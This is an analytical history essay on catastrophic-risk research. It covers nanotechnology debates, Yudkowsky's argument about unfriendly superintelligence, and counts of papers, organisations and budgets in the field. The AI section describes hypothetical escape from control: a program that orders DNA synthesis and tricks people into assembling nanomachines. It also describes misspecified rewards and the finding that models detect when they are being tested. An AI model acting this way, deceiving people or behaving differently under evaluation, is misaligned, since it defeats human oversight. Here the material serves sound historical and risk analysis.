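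He called the other half crisis instability. A country that expects to fall behind does best to attack while it is still as strong as its rival, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even sooner. During the Cold War, missile submarines could survive a surprise attack and strike back, which made attacking first much less attractive. Gubrud and Bostrom feared that nanotechnology would remove that protection.

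Factories turning out conventional weapons in enormous numbers might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if no replicator escaped. But this argument assumes that energy, raw materials and testing would not slow the factories down, which nobody could check because the factories did not exist. The more general claim that military pressure can defeat good engineering had better support. Countries could have used nuclear technology only in power stations, but they also put thousands of warheads on alert.

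### Joy's call to give up some research

Bill Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from bombs, which explode only once, because engineered organisms and robots may be able to copy themselves. Anyone with the right knowledge might also be able to use these technologies, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals.

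Joy was alarmed partly by how soon he expected these technologies to arrive. Conversations with physicists around 1990 had persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within 20 years, and that by 2030 computers would be powerful enough for an intelligent robot. He was wrong about assemblers, but his forecast about computers has held up much better.

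Joy considered Drexler's shield and rejected it, because an immune system for the biosphere might malfunction and attack the biosphere. He concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the relinquishment of biological weapons, which the United States had given up unilaterally before most countries banned them by treaty. He admitted that compliance would be difficult to check. Nuclear tests are easy to detect and governments ran most of the early nuclear research, but companies worldwide were developing the new technologies for commercial reasons. Inspectors would have to examine those companies' secrets on an unprecedented scale.

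The ban on biological weapons was a poor precedent for what Joy proposed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then broke it with a vast secret weapons programme. Countries that kept their word had given up a weapon their generals did not much want, whereas Joy was asking them to give up possible cures and cheap goods. Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Joy found allies in the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who called for a moratorium, according to a workshop paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). No government imposed a moratorium on nanotechnology.

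### Rules for machines that did not exist

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found in the 1980s, wanted molecular nanotechnology to go ahead under rules set by its developers. Twelve people drafted the rules at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The most important rule was that artificial replicators should not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making them depend on an artificial "vitamin" or on instructions broadcast from outside.

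The guidelines also called for encrypted blueprints. If a copying error changes part of an encrypted file, the file decodes into nonsense. A machine with a faulty copy could then build nothing, so the machines could not evolve by passing on small changes as living things do.

The workshop did not endorse any treaty. According to the guidelines, a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. The drafters looked instead to the US National Institutes of Health's 1970s rules on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily. Joy attended a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. By April 2006 the guidelines were in their sixth draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006).

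The comparison with recombinant DNA was flawed because biologists in the 1970s were already splicing genes, so there were experiments to review, but nobody in 1999 could build a replicator. The guidelines might one day prevent an accident, but they offered little protection against terrorists and almost none against an arms race.

Chris Phoenix, an inventor, and Mike Treder, a businessman, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002 to work on these harder problems. In its founding announcement, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) hoped for a world that used the technology widely while "effective administration" limited malicious uses. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed manufacturing inside a fairly large, self-contained and centrally controlled "nanofactory". Its working parts could not leave the nanofactory,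 and its controls could stop it from making weapons.

A locked nanofactory would prevent grey goo, but it would protect against war only if nobody else built an unlocked one. Phoenix thought some kind of international administration would probably be necessary and wanted governments to start planning. In the FAS Public Interest Report's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), he said there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. The Center gave a presentation at the US Environmental Protection Agency, but WorldChanging's *Revolution in a Box* (2006), an interview with its founders, described the Center as "a couple of volunteers".

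Drexler had moved away from the grey goo scenario by then. In 2004 he and Phoenix argued in a paper that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators, and he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". Specialists now worried mainly about weapons, although the public was still hearing about grey goo.

### Drexler against Smalley

All of these dangers depended on whether assemblers were possible. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, was sure they were not. Smalley was also a leading advocate of government nanotechnology research and thought that frightening speculation threatened public support for it. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, the journalist Rudy Baum (2003) introduced four letters in which the two men debated the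 question.

Smalley had set out his first objection in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would need several "fingers" to hold all the atoms involved. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger would often stay attached.

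Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours by ordinary chemical bonds. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins.

Smalley took this as an admission that the assembler would need something like enzymes, which work in water. A machine that relied on them could make the kinds of materials living things make, but not steel or a silicon crystal. To do without water, Drexler would have to find another way to guide molecules into place, and chemists had not found one in centuries.

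In his second letter, Drexler described a factory in which tiny conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together, without enzymes, living cells or swarms of replicators. The arms could line the molecules up in the best position and press them together repeatedly until they reacted, and they would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He had given the supporting calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis.

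Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because many atoms have to move in the right way at the same time. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short". He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children. Smalley had recently spoken to about 700 school students in the Houston area. Of the 30 students who wrote the best essays for the occasion, nearly half believed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

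The argument about fingers did not address Drexler's proposal. The objection that only a few reactions would work was better, but it was a prediction about experiments that hardly anyone had tried, and so was Drexler's confidence that many would. Also in 2003, a Japanese group reported using the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. This showed that at least one such operation was possible, but a factory would need to do billions of them quickly and almost without error.

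### How officials came to focus on particles

Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. An early version of the Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 would have commissioned a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together by themselves, as they do in a snowflake. Congress also asked for advice on more extreme ideas, such as self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence.

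The question about self-assembly was easy to answer, since manufacturers already used the process to make membranes and medical sensors. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) also examined Drexler's ideas. It found that his arguments used accepted science but described machines that nobody yet had the tools to build. Nobody could reliably predict their speed, error rates or energy waste. The report therefore recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. It supported neither Smalley's certainty nor Drexler's, and it gave officials no reason to prepare for an arms race.

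Nanotechnology became a political issue in Britain. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a murderous swarm of nanobots, had alarmed the nanotechnology industry, and newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Many experts at a workshop they held thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some participants also wanted more research on nanotubes and other very small particles, which might harm health in unpredictable ways.

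Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist on the working group, recalled in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009) that the physicists dealt with grey goo "from first principles". The medical hazards were harder because nobody knew enough about how such small particles affect living cells, so the group reasoned from known dangers. Carbon nanotubes are long and thin like asbestos fibres, and rounder particles resemble those in polluted air.

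The final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), called for immediate research on the effects of nanoparticles and for rules to control exposure. This advice was sensible because companies were already selling products that contained the particles, factory workers might be breathing them in, and toxicologists had methods for studying them. In 2008 a team that included Ken Donaldson of the University of Edinburgh found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice. Yet Seaton considered the danger to public health small compared with epidemics or alcohol, and by 2009 he knew of nobody harmed by engineered nanomaterials.

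American spending on research into the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology rose from $48.3 million in 2007 to $74.5 million in 2009, or from 3.4% to 4.4% of the nanotechnology budget. The total since 2005 later reached nearly $650 million, and more than $350 million more went to education and to studies of ethical, legal and other social questions, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget*. Andrew Maynard, who had co-chaired the American government's working group on the subject, wrote in 2009 that research, standards and committees had multiplied since the Royal Society's report.

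Hundreds of people were working on the risks of nanotechnology, but few of them worked on molecular manufacturing, because the word "nanotechnology" had changed its meaning. Drexler had popularised it in the 1980s for machines that build with atomic precision, but by 2003 it covered so much other work that he had started calling his own subject "molecular manufacturing". According to a critical article in The New Atlantis, Congress had wanted some money to go to this original idea, but virtually all of it had gone to "far more mundane nanoscale research".

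The extreme risk was neglected because the scientists who looked at it mostly judged it impossible or too uncertain to plan for. Their judgement about grey goo looks fairly good so far. It was less helpful on the arms race, which does not require a free-living replicator and which neither academy examined in depth.

### Atomically precise manufacturing today

Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. Researchers can place atoms precisely, though slowly and in only a few materials. In one method, they cover a silicon surface with hydrogen, remove chosen hydrogen atoms with a fine metal tip, and put other atoms in the gaps. Australian scientists used this method in 2004 to insert single phosphorus atoms into silicon, and in 2025 a company that grew out of that work reported using it to make a quantum processor with 11 quantum bits. Also in 2025, a team associated with the Canadian company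 CBN Nano Technologies described using specially designed molecules to remove individual hydrogen atoms from a silicon probe. This is much closer to Drexler's mechanical chemistry, but it is only one step in a very long process.

Biology has advanced further. Drexler suggested in 1981 that designed proteins could be a first route to molecular machines, and David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for learning to design them. These proteins mostly work in water, as Smalley said they would have to. The National Research Council noted in 2006 that manufacturers would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years if the smallest features on computer chips kept halving every five years. That would be around 2046, long after the date Joy expected and more than a decade after Phoenix's three decades end. Manufacturers could then make very small circuits, but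 they would still not have a machine that could copy itself.

### The Singularity Institute changes its mind

The first organisation devoted to superhuman machine intelligence was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, founded it in July 2000 with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" was the moment when machines would become more intelligent than people and start to improve themselves. Yudkowsky, then 20, wanted the institute to bring it about quickly, partly because he thought nanotechnology weapons might destroy humanity first.

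He was not very worried about the machine itself, because he believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Within a year he was taking the danger more seriously, and in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length technical proposal, he argued that designers would have to deliberately give the machine benevolent goals. Over the next few years he abandoned the older belief altogether, and in 2008 he published a series of essays about how he had made the mistake.

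The institute moved to California's Silicon Valley in 2005 and focused its work on the dangers. It still wanted to build a superhuman machine, because Yudkowsky thought that somebody would eventually build one and that the best protection was for a careful team to work out how to make a safe one first. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013.

### Yudkowsky's argument

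Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, one on common errors in judging risk and the other on artificial intelligence. The second, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, starts from the fact that humans have known only one kind of highly intelligent mind. People everywhere share the same basic emotions because they share an evolutionary history. A machine would have no reason to feel pity or ambition unless its design produced them. Because people have known no other kind of mind, they easily assume that any intelligent being would have human emotions. Old science fiction magazines, for example, showed monsters carrying off beautiful women, though a real alien would have no reason to find a woman attractive.

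Yudkowsky treated intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards some result, and thought a mind could have a great deal of that ability whatever result it was aiming for. He illustrated this with a deliberately silly argument: a superintelligent machine could build enormous cheesecakes, so the future will be full of them. The argument lacks a reason for the machine to want cheesecakes. Predictions that a superintelligence would be kind because it would be clever enough to see the value of kindness likewise lack a reason for it to want to be kind.

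Such a machine could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for the material they are made of or for the land and energy they depend on. Bostrom's calculating machine was dangerous for the same reason.

Yudkowsky saw two ways that an attempt to give a machine good goals could fail. Designers might choose a bad goal, or they might choose a good one but build a machine that pursues something else. To illustrate the second failure, he retold a story about an army computer trained to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the computer learned to recognise cloudy days instead. The story may well be a legend, but machine learning systems do make this kind of mistake. In the same way, a machine rewarded during training for making people smile might cover the solar system with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

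People could correct an ordinary machine that made this mistake. Yudkowsky feared that they would not get the chance with a machine able to improve its own design, because it might become far more capable very suddenly. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. In Fermi's, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the one before. Over 10,000 generations, that ratio multiplies the starting number by about 400, while a ratio of 0.9994 divides it by about 400. If each improvement to an intelligent machine led on average to slightly more than one further improvement, progress that had been slow for years could suddenly accelerate in the same way.

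He also tried to explain how a program without hands could threaten anyone. It might learn to design proteins, email the genetic sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pay or trick someone into mixing the results. The proteins would form a simple molecular machine that could build better ones. The danger in this scenario would depend partly on whether Drexler was right about molecular nanotechnology, which the program would have to invent. But nanotechnology was only one example of what a more intelligent opponent might think of.

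Yudkowsky thought safety work had to start early because safety could not be added at the end. Some of the most popular methods, including neural networks, produced systems that even their designers could not understand. If researchers reached superhuman intelligence by such methods, they might have to discard decades of work and start again to make it safe, and their competitors would not wait. Nobody knew when superhuman intelligence would arrive. Experts had been wrong in both directions before, and Yudkowsky thought this uncertainty was no reason to assume it was far off.

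He was sceptical of the kind of ban that Joy wanted. He argued that a rule that works only if everyone obeys it will fail, and that even one that needs a large majority is very hard to achieve. A technical solution needs only one team with enough talent and money. But that team must get there first and then gain enough power to prevent harm from everyone else's mistakes, which is an alarming amount to ask of any small group.

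The claim that a machine can be capable without sharing human aims does not depend on a sudden jump in ability. In a long online debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, Robin Hanson accepted that machines might transform the economy but disputed the jump. Hanson argued that useful improvements usually come from many places and spread through trade and copying, so one project was unlikely to overtake the rest of the world in a few weeks. If he was right, people would have more chances to notice and correct problems, and it would matter less whether the first system was perfect.

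### How AI researchers responded

Most researchers in artificial intelligence paid no attention. People in the field had been promising human-level machines since the 1950s and had lost funding more than once when they failed to deliver, so many saw talk of superintelligence as an embarrassment. Yudkowsky also had no degree and had published little in academic journals. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook, was an important exception. Published at the end of 2009, it briefly summarized his chapter and his advice to design friendliness in from the start.

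As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. About two dozen leading computer scientists met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The organizers chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. The panel also discussed nearer problems, such as criminals using the technology and legal responsibility for what machines do.

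In its interim report, published that August, the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion" and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Some members wanted to reassure the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz told the *New York Times* that the ideas of some technologists resembled religious belief in the Rapture. But the panel agreed that more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems would be useful, which was close to part of what Yudkowsky was asking for.

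Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had served as the institute's director of research, also criticized its position. In 2010 he disputed what he called its "Scary Idea", the claim that advanced AI built without a proof of its safety would almost certainly destroy humanity. Goertzel agreed there was a risk but found no rigorous argument for near certainty. He also doubted that anyone could prove a mind safe in advance, and expected people to learn more by building and studying early systems.

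Loss of control over AI is now a mainstream subject. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treated it as a serious risk but noted that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The report also found that AI models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave in ordinary use.

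## How large was the gap, measured in papers, organisations and money?

The best-known evidence that scholars neglected humanity's survival is a comparison between the number of papers on that subject and the number on dung beetles. The result depends heavily on the search terms. Counts of organisations depend just as much on which ones qualify. Budgets are harder to find, and the useful figures come from shortly after the 2000s, but they show most clearly how small the new groups were.

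### Papers

In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about how dung flies live than about existential risks, but he gave no figures. He recognised that people worked on individual dangers, since in the same paper he mentioned a "vast literature" on preventing nuclear war and suggested more money for the existing asteroid searches. His complaint was that hardly anyone studied threats to humanity's whole future as a subject in its own right.

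*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) charted the number of papers on several topics in the academic database Scopus as of August 2012. There were about 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. The other topics were Star Trek and zinc oxalate, a chemical compound. The version covered in Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* included snowboarding as a comparison. Bostrom evidently picked these topics for effect, but fairer comparisons would not have changed the small number for human extinction.

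The bigger weakness is that a search for one phrase misses work that uses different words. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that writers on human extinction also use the overlapping terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". A paper on nuclear winter might use none of the three. Bostrom acknowledged in an endnote that a great deal of academic work dealt with individual existential risks.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as possible, tested the comparison in *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019). The contributor used Google Scholar, which covers more kinds of document than Scopus, and counted only results since the start of 2018. There were 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the search raised the extinction count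 to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180.

The beetles' lead disappeared when the contributor excluded results that Google Scholar listed only as citations, which cut the beetle count to 1,080 and hardly affected the other count. But in a sample of the papers, all the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the others had nothing to do with human survival. The contributor concluded that there were still more papers on beetles, and added that governments probably spent far more on preventing extinction than on beetles, which a count of papers would not show.

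That search left out nuclear war and pandemics, the two hazards with the most researchers. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods addressed this in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). They repeated Bostrom's Scopus search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. Both numbers had more than doubled since 2012, so the ratio had hardly changed. But they also found 7,166 papers on genocide, and they reported a huge amount of research on nuclear war, pandemics and genetically engineered bioweapons. They thought Bostrom was too attached to his own terms.

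Schuster and Woods included genocide because they thought it should count as existential, since its perpetrators try to permanently remove some ways of being human from the world. Their point about search terms does not depend on this argument.

Their figures from JSTOR, an archive mainly of the humanities and social sciences, are less convincing. They got 66,809 results for human extinction, more than the 43,926 for genocide, but only a little over 100 for existential risk. The human extinction figure is almost exactly half the 134,089 results for "extinction" alone. The search probably picked up any document containing both "human" and "extinction", including articles about people wiping out animals.

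Searching for "human extinction" finds too little of the relevant work, while searching for a named hazard returns mostly irrelevant papers. Most papers on nuclear war discuss deterrence, treaties or history, and most papers on pandemics concern outbreaks that could not come close to ending civilisation. Neither search therefore measures how many people were studying the worst outcomes.

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) selected relevant documents more carefully in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They started with all 3,437 documents in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped documents that cited the same works and removed groups on other subjects, such as patients who felt that an illness threatened their existence. That left 1,105 documents for the review.

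The number of documents published each year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, an average growth of around 23% a year. Some of the growth reflects a change of vocabulary. "Existential risk" got its present meaning in 2002 and "global catastrophic risk" came into use in 2008, so the search could easily miss a book like Leslie's from 1996. Some of the counted documents also mention the terms only in passing. But the 2010 count is so low that even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant works, the true total for that year would be only about 100.

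The field may since have caught up with dung beetle research. Scopus gained about 1,200 dung beetle papers between the 2012 and 2020 searches, or roughly 160 a year. The comparison is rough, because OpenAlex covers more kinds of document than Scopus and Jehn and colleagues searched the full text where they could.

Their groups also help explain the disagreement over search terms. Artificial intelligence has the most documents, closely followed by climate change. Nuclear war has no group of its own, although researchers have studied it for decades. Most of them presumably see no need to call it a global catastrophic risk. Molecular nanotechnology has no group either, but that is more likely because very few people write about it.

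### Organisations

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank founded by Seth Baum and colleagues in 2011, tried to list everyone working on these dangers. In December 2012 it published a directory of 117 organisations. The compilers merged several older lists, removed unrelated groups and wrote a short description of each remaining one. Most of the organisations were in the United States, and the compilers expected that they had missed many elsewhere.

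Barrett, Baum and colleagues (2013) published a longer version that July. Its heading gives the total as 131, though the list has 130 entries. The table below sorts them by the main hazard in each organisation's name or description. It puts disarmament groups under weapons of mass destruction. Organisations that cover several unrelated hazards, or none in particular, are in the last row.

| Main hazard | Entries |
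| --- | --- |
| Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | 22 |
| Disease and biological weapons | 19 |
| Nanotechnology | 10 |
| Several emerging technologies | 5 |
| Artificial intelligence, robots and brain simulation | 3 |
| Asteroids | 2 |
| General, environmental or mixed | 69 |

The directory lists five times as many organisations for nanotechnology as for asteroids, but this comparison is badly misleading. It leaves out NASA, which paid for most of the asteroid search. The ten nanotechnology entries include the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated the American government's huge research programme, as well as a news website, a database on ethics and a Yale project on how the public perceives the risks. Only the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was described as working mainly to avoid the technology's worst uses.

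The three entries for artificial intelligence are just as mixed. The Blue Brain Project was trying to simulate a brain, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control was worried about military robots, and only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was devoted to making superhuman machines safe. A few other organisations worked on artificial intelligence alongside different dangers. Leverage Research, for example, listed it with totalitarianism.

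The directory also dates from after the 2000s. GCRI itself did not exist in 2009, nor did the Cambridge group that became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The growth between the two versions is weak evidence of new activity, because the compilers had found more organisations in an old field. The 15 additions included the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, both dating from the early Cold War. Eight of the 15 worked mainly on nuclear weapons or disarmament.

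In GCRI's *Organization Directory Updates*, Baum called the directory "Exhibit A" against the "somewhat widespread myth" that global catastrophic risk was a fringe topic nobody cared about. Whenever someone repeated the myth, he and his colleagues sent them a link.

He was right that the hazards were not a fringe concern. The directory lists the Department of Defense, the World Health Organization's outbreak programme and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But GCRI included any organisation that did some work on the subject, even if it mostly did other things, so the Americas Society, a forum on Latin American politics and business, counts as much as a group founded to prevent human extinction. Many of these organisations would probably not have described their work as being about "global catastrophic risk". The directory also went out of date quickly. A later guide, *The map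 of organizations, sites and people involved in x-risks prevention*, mentions that many of the directory's links had stopped working.

Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom founded in 2005, made a narrower count in 2014 for a report he was preparing for the Global Challenges Foundation. He used his own knowledge, internet searches and links from other sites to find 19 organisations that worked on more than one global catastrophic risk, then counted how many dealt with each risk. Artificial intelligence was less neglected than he had expected.

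This was a real finding, but Armstrong's rule for choosing organisations made it more likely. The rule excluded specialist bodies such as the World Health Organization, however large, because they worked on only one of the risks. The groups that qualified included the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, GCRI and the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. People worried about emerging technologies had started or shaped most of these. Armstrong also did not estimate how much each organisation spent on each danger, so a page on a think tank's website could count as much as a research team.

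### Money

In February 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell, which was deciding what to recommend to large donors, published a short review of groups that worked on global catastrophic risks in general. It estimated that the two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had an annual budget of about $1.1 million. All the general groups together had a few million dollars. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had one employee, whom it shared with the Future of Humanity Institute.

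GiveWell called the review a shallow investigation, and it relied mainly on conversations with two people from the field. Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, supplied that institute's figure, which covered the equivalent of 12 full-time staff, conferences and Oxford's overhead charges. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figure came from its 2012 tax return. Neither figure is for the 2000s, when both groups were probably smaller.

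If anything, the two budgets overstate the work on extreme risks. Shulman explained that academic grants often pulled the Oxford institute's research towards what the funders wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also studied human rationality and technological forecasting. But the total for general groups would be several times larger if it included the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which made grants of about $10 million in 2011. GiveWell left the fund out because most of its money went to climate change.

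Private donors alone gave far more to nuclear security. GiveWell's *Nuclear security* (2013) cites an estimate that foundations gave $31 million a year between 2010 and 2012. The MacArthur Foundation gave about $8.5 million in 2012, nearly four times the combined budgets of the Oxford institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative spent another $14 million that year, mostly from other sources. Governments spent much more than private donors on nuclear security, and they also spent heavily on biodefence. The American civilian biodefence budget alone had passed $5 billion a year in the mid-2000s.

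Yet five foundations provided nearly nine tenths of the $31 million, so the nuclear field could lose a large part of its private income if one of them withdrew. This happened when MacArthur, the largest, decided in 2021 to wind down its nuclear grants.

The asteroid search, an official programme with a mandate from Congress, was closer in size to the new groups in the 2000s. Its budget was $4 million in 2009 and had grown to $40 million by 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. The 2009 figure was about what all the general groups together had a few years later.

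How neglected a problem is also depends on its importance. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* cites a 2010 National Research Council estimate that the remaining danger from asteroids was equivalent to fewer than 100 deaths a year. NASA's $40 million in 2014 was therefore at least $400,000 for each expected death. At the same rate, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.1 million would match an expected loss of just under three deaths a year, which in a world of 7 billion people is equivalent to a yearly chance of human extinction of about 1 in 2.5 billion.

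Anyone who thought machine intelligence was more dangerous than that had to conclude that it got less money than asteroids relative to its importance. The calculation treats one institute's budget as all spending on the problem, but even if the true total was ten times larger, the threshold would still be only 1 in 250 million. It also counts only people already alive.

A sceptic could still object that extra money helps only if there is something useful to spend it on. An astronomer with another million dollars could search more of the sky, but nobody knew what research would make a superhuman machine safe, or whether anyone could do it so many years before such a machine existed. The figures are strong evidence that the problem was neglected, but much weaker evidence that more money would have solved it.

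### What was neglected

Nuclear war, disease and asteroids all had official programmes, so the world did not neglect global catastrophic risks as a whole. It did neglect work on preventing disasters from molecular nanotechnology and superhuman machine intelligence, as distinct from work on the technologies themselves.

The claim that people neglected extreme outcomes is much broader, because it applies to old hazards too. The Global Challenges Foundation made this argument in 2015 in *Twelve Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation*, the report for which Armstrong had made his count. The foundation found that surveys of risk often included nuclear war, climate change and pandemics but left out the worst possible outcomes of each. One reason was that researchers commonly report the range that they are 95% confident contains the answer, and readers then forget about whatever lies outside it.

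The foundation's main example was climate change. Most reports left warming of more than 5 or 6°C out of their tables and graphs, although the foundation said research by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change often gave such warming a probability of 1 to 5%. Nuclear winter fits the same pattern, and engineered pandemics do to some extent. Asteroids are the exception, because NASA looked for the largest ones first.

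Comparisons between hazards were also rare. The World Economic Forum had published a report on global risks every year since 2006, comparing wars, epidemics and financial crises. But the Global Challenges Foundation complained that most such reports did not separate dangers with limited effects from those that might end civilisation. Bostrom had roughly ranked the possible causes of extinction by probability in 2002, mostly on his own judgement. The foundation believed that its own report was the first scientific attempt to estimate even rough probabilities for a whole list of such outcomes.

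Comparing dangers was probably the cheapest part of the gap to fill, because it takes a few researchers and no telescopes or vaccine factories. Governments had separate offices for asteroids, epidemics and nuclear weapons, each with its own budget to defend. None of them was responsible for working out whether another $10 million would do more good in the asteroid search, in research on nuclear winter or in work on a machine that nobody had built.

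## Why did governments and global organisations leave these dangers aside?

Governments have little reason to pay for protection that benefits the whole world, and politicians have little reason to worry about what happens after they leave office. But these incentives can't fully explain why governments neglected molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence, because they also apply to asteroids, and the United States paid for an asteroid search. The main difference was that neither technology had ever caused a disaster. No agency was responsible for preventing one, and most of the experts whom officials consulted thought the worst scenarios were far-fetched.

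### Paying for everyone else

How much a country underpays for a global public good depends on its share of the benefit. Suppose the first $10 million a year of safety research would reduce the world's expected losses by $1 billion, and each further $10 million would reduce them by half as much as the one before. The seventh $10 million would save about $16 million, which is more than it costs. The eighth would save less than $8 million, so the world as a whole should stop at $70 million a year.

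Now suppose one country pays the whole cost and would suffer 5% of the loss. It gains $50 million from the first $10 million, $25 million from the second and $12.5 million from the third. The fourth would bring only about $6 million, so it stops at $30 million. A country that would suffer 25% of the loss, roughly the American share of the world economy in the 2000s, would stop at $50 million.

Selfish countries in this example spend something, but too little. The asteroid search fits that pattern, since the United States paid for the cheap part and left the expensive part unfunded. The pattern does not explain why governments spent almost nothing on keeping superhuman machines under control. If American officials had believed in the danger, they would have had a selfish reason to fund at least a small programme.

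Unlike asteroid defence, caution about a new technology can also put a country at a disadvantage. A country that slowed its own nanotechnology research might lose industries and weapons to its rivals, while the whole world shared the extra safety. This is a good explanation of why no government adopted Joy's proposal to give up some research, but it does not explain well why so few paid anyone to study the dangers, since such studies would not have lost them any markets.

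### Mandates written after disasters

Governments usually put somebody in charge of a danger after it has hurt people. WHO members rewrote their health regulations after SARS, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001. Bostrom similarly argued that whole cultures learned to manage wars, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error. That method cannot work for human extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

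In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) contrasted rare catastrophes with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin something they share, such as a fishing ground. Fishermen can see their catches fall and agree on limits after a few bad years, but people have no such experience of a rare catastrophe to learn from. Wiener considered this a better argument for early precautions than uncertainty. He also suggested that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, while the public usually worries more about familiar risks. That was true of asteroids, but in the 2000s most experts on artificial intelligence were not worried about losing control of it.

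Asteroid impacts had something close to a precedent, while people worried about self-replicating machines had only calculations to show. No impact had destroyed a city in recorded history, but geologists had found the Chicxulub crater, and in July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks about as wide as the Earth. Congress set its first asteroid search goal four years later.

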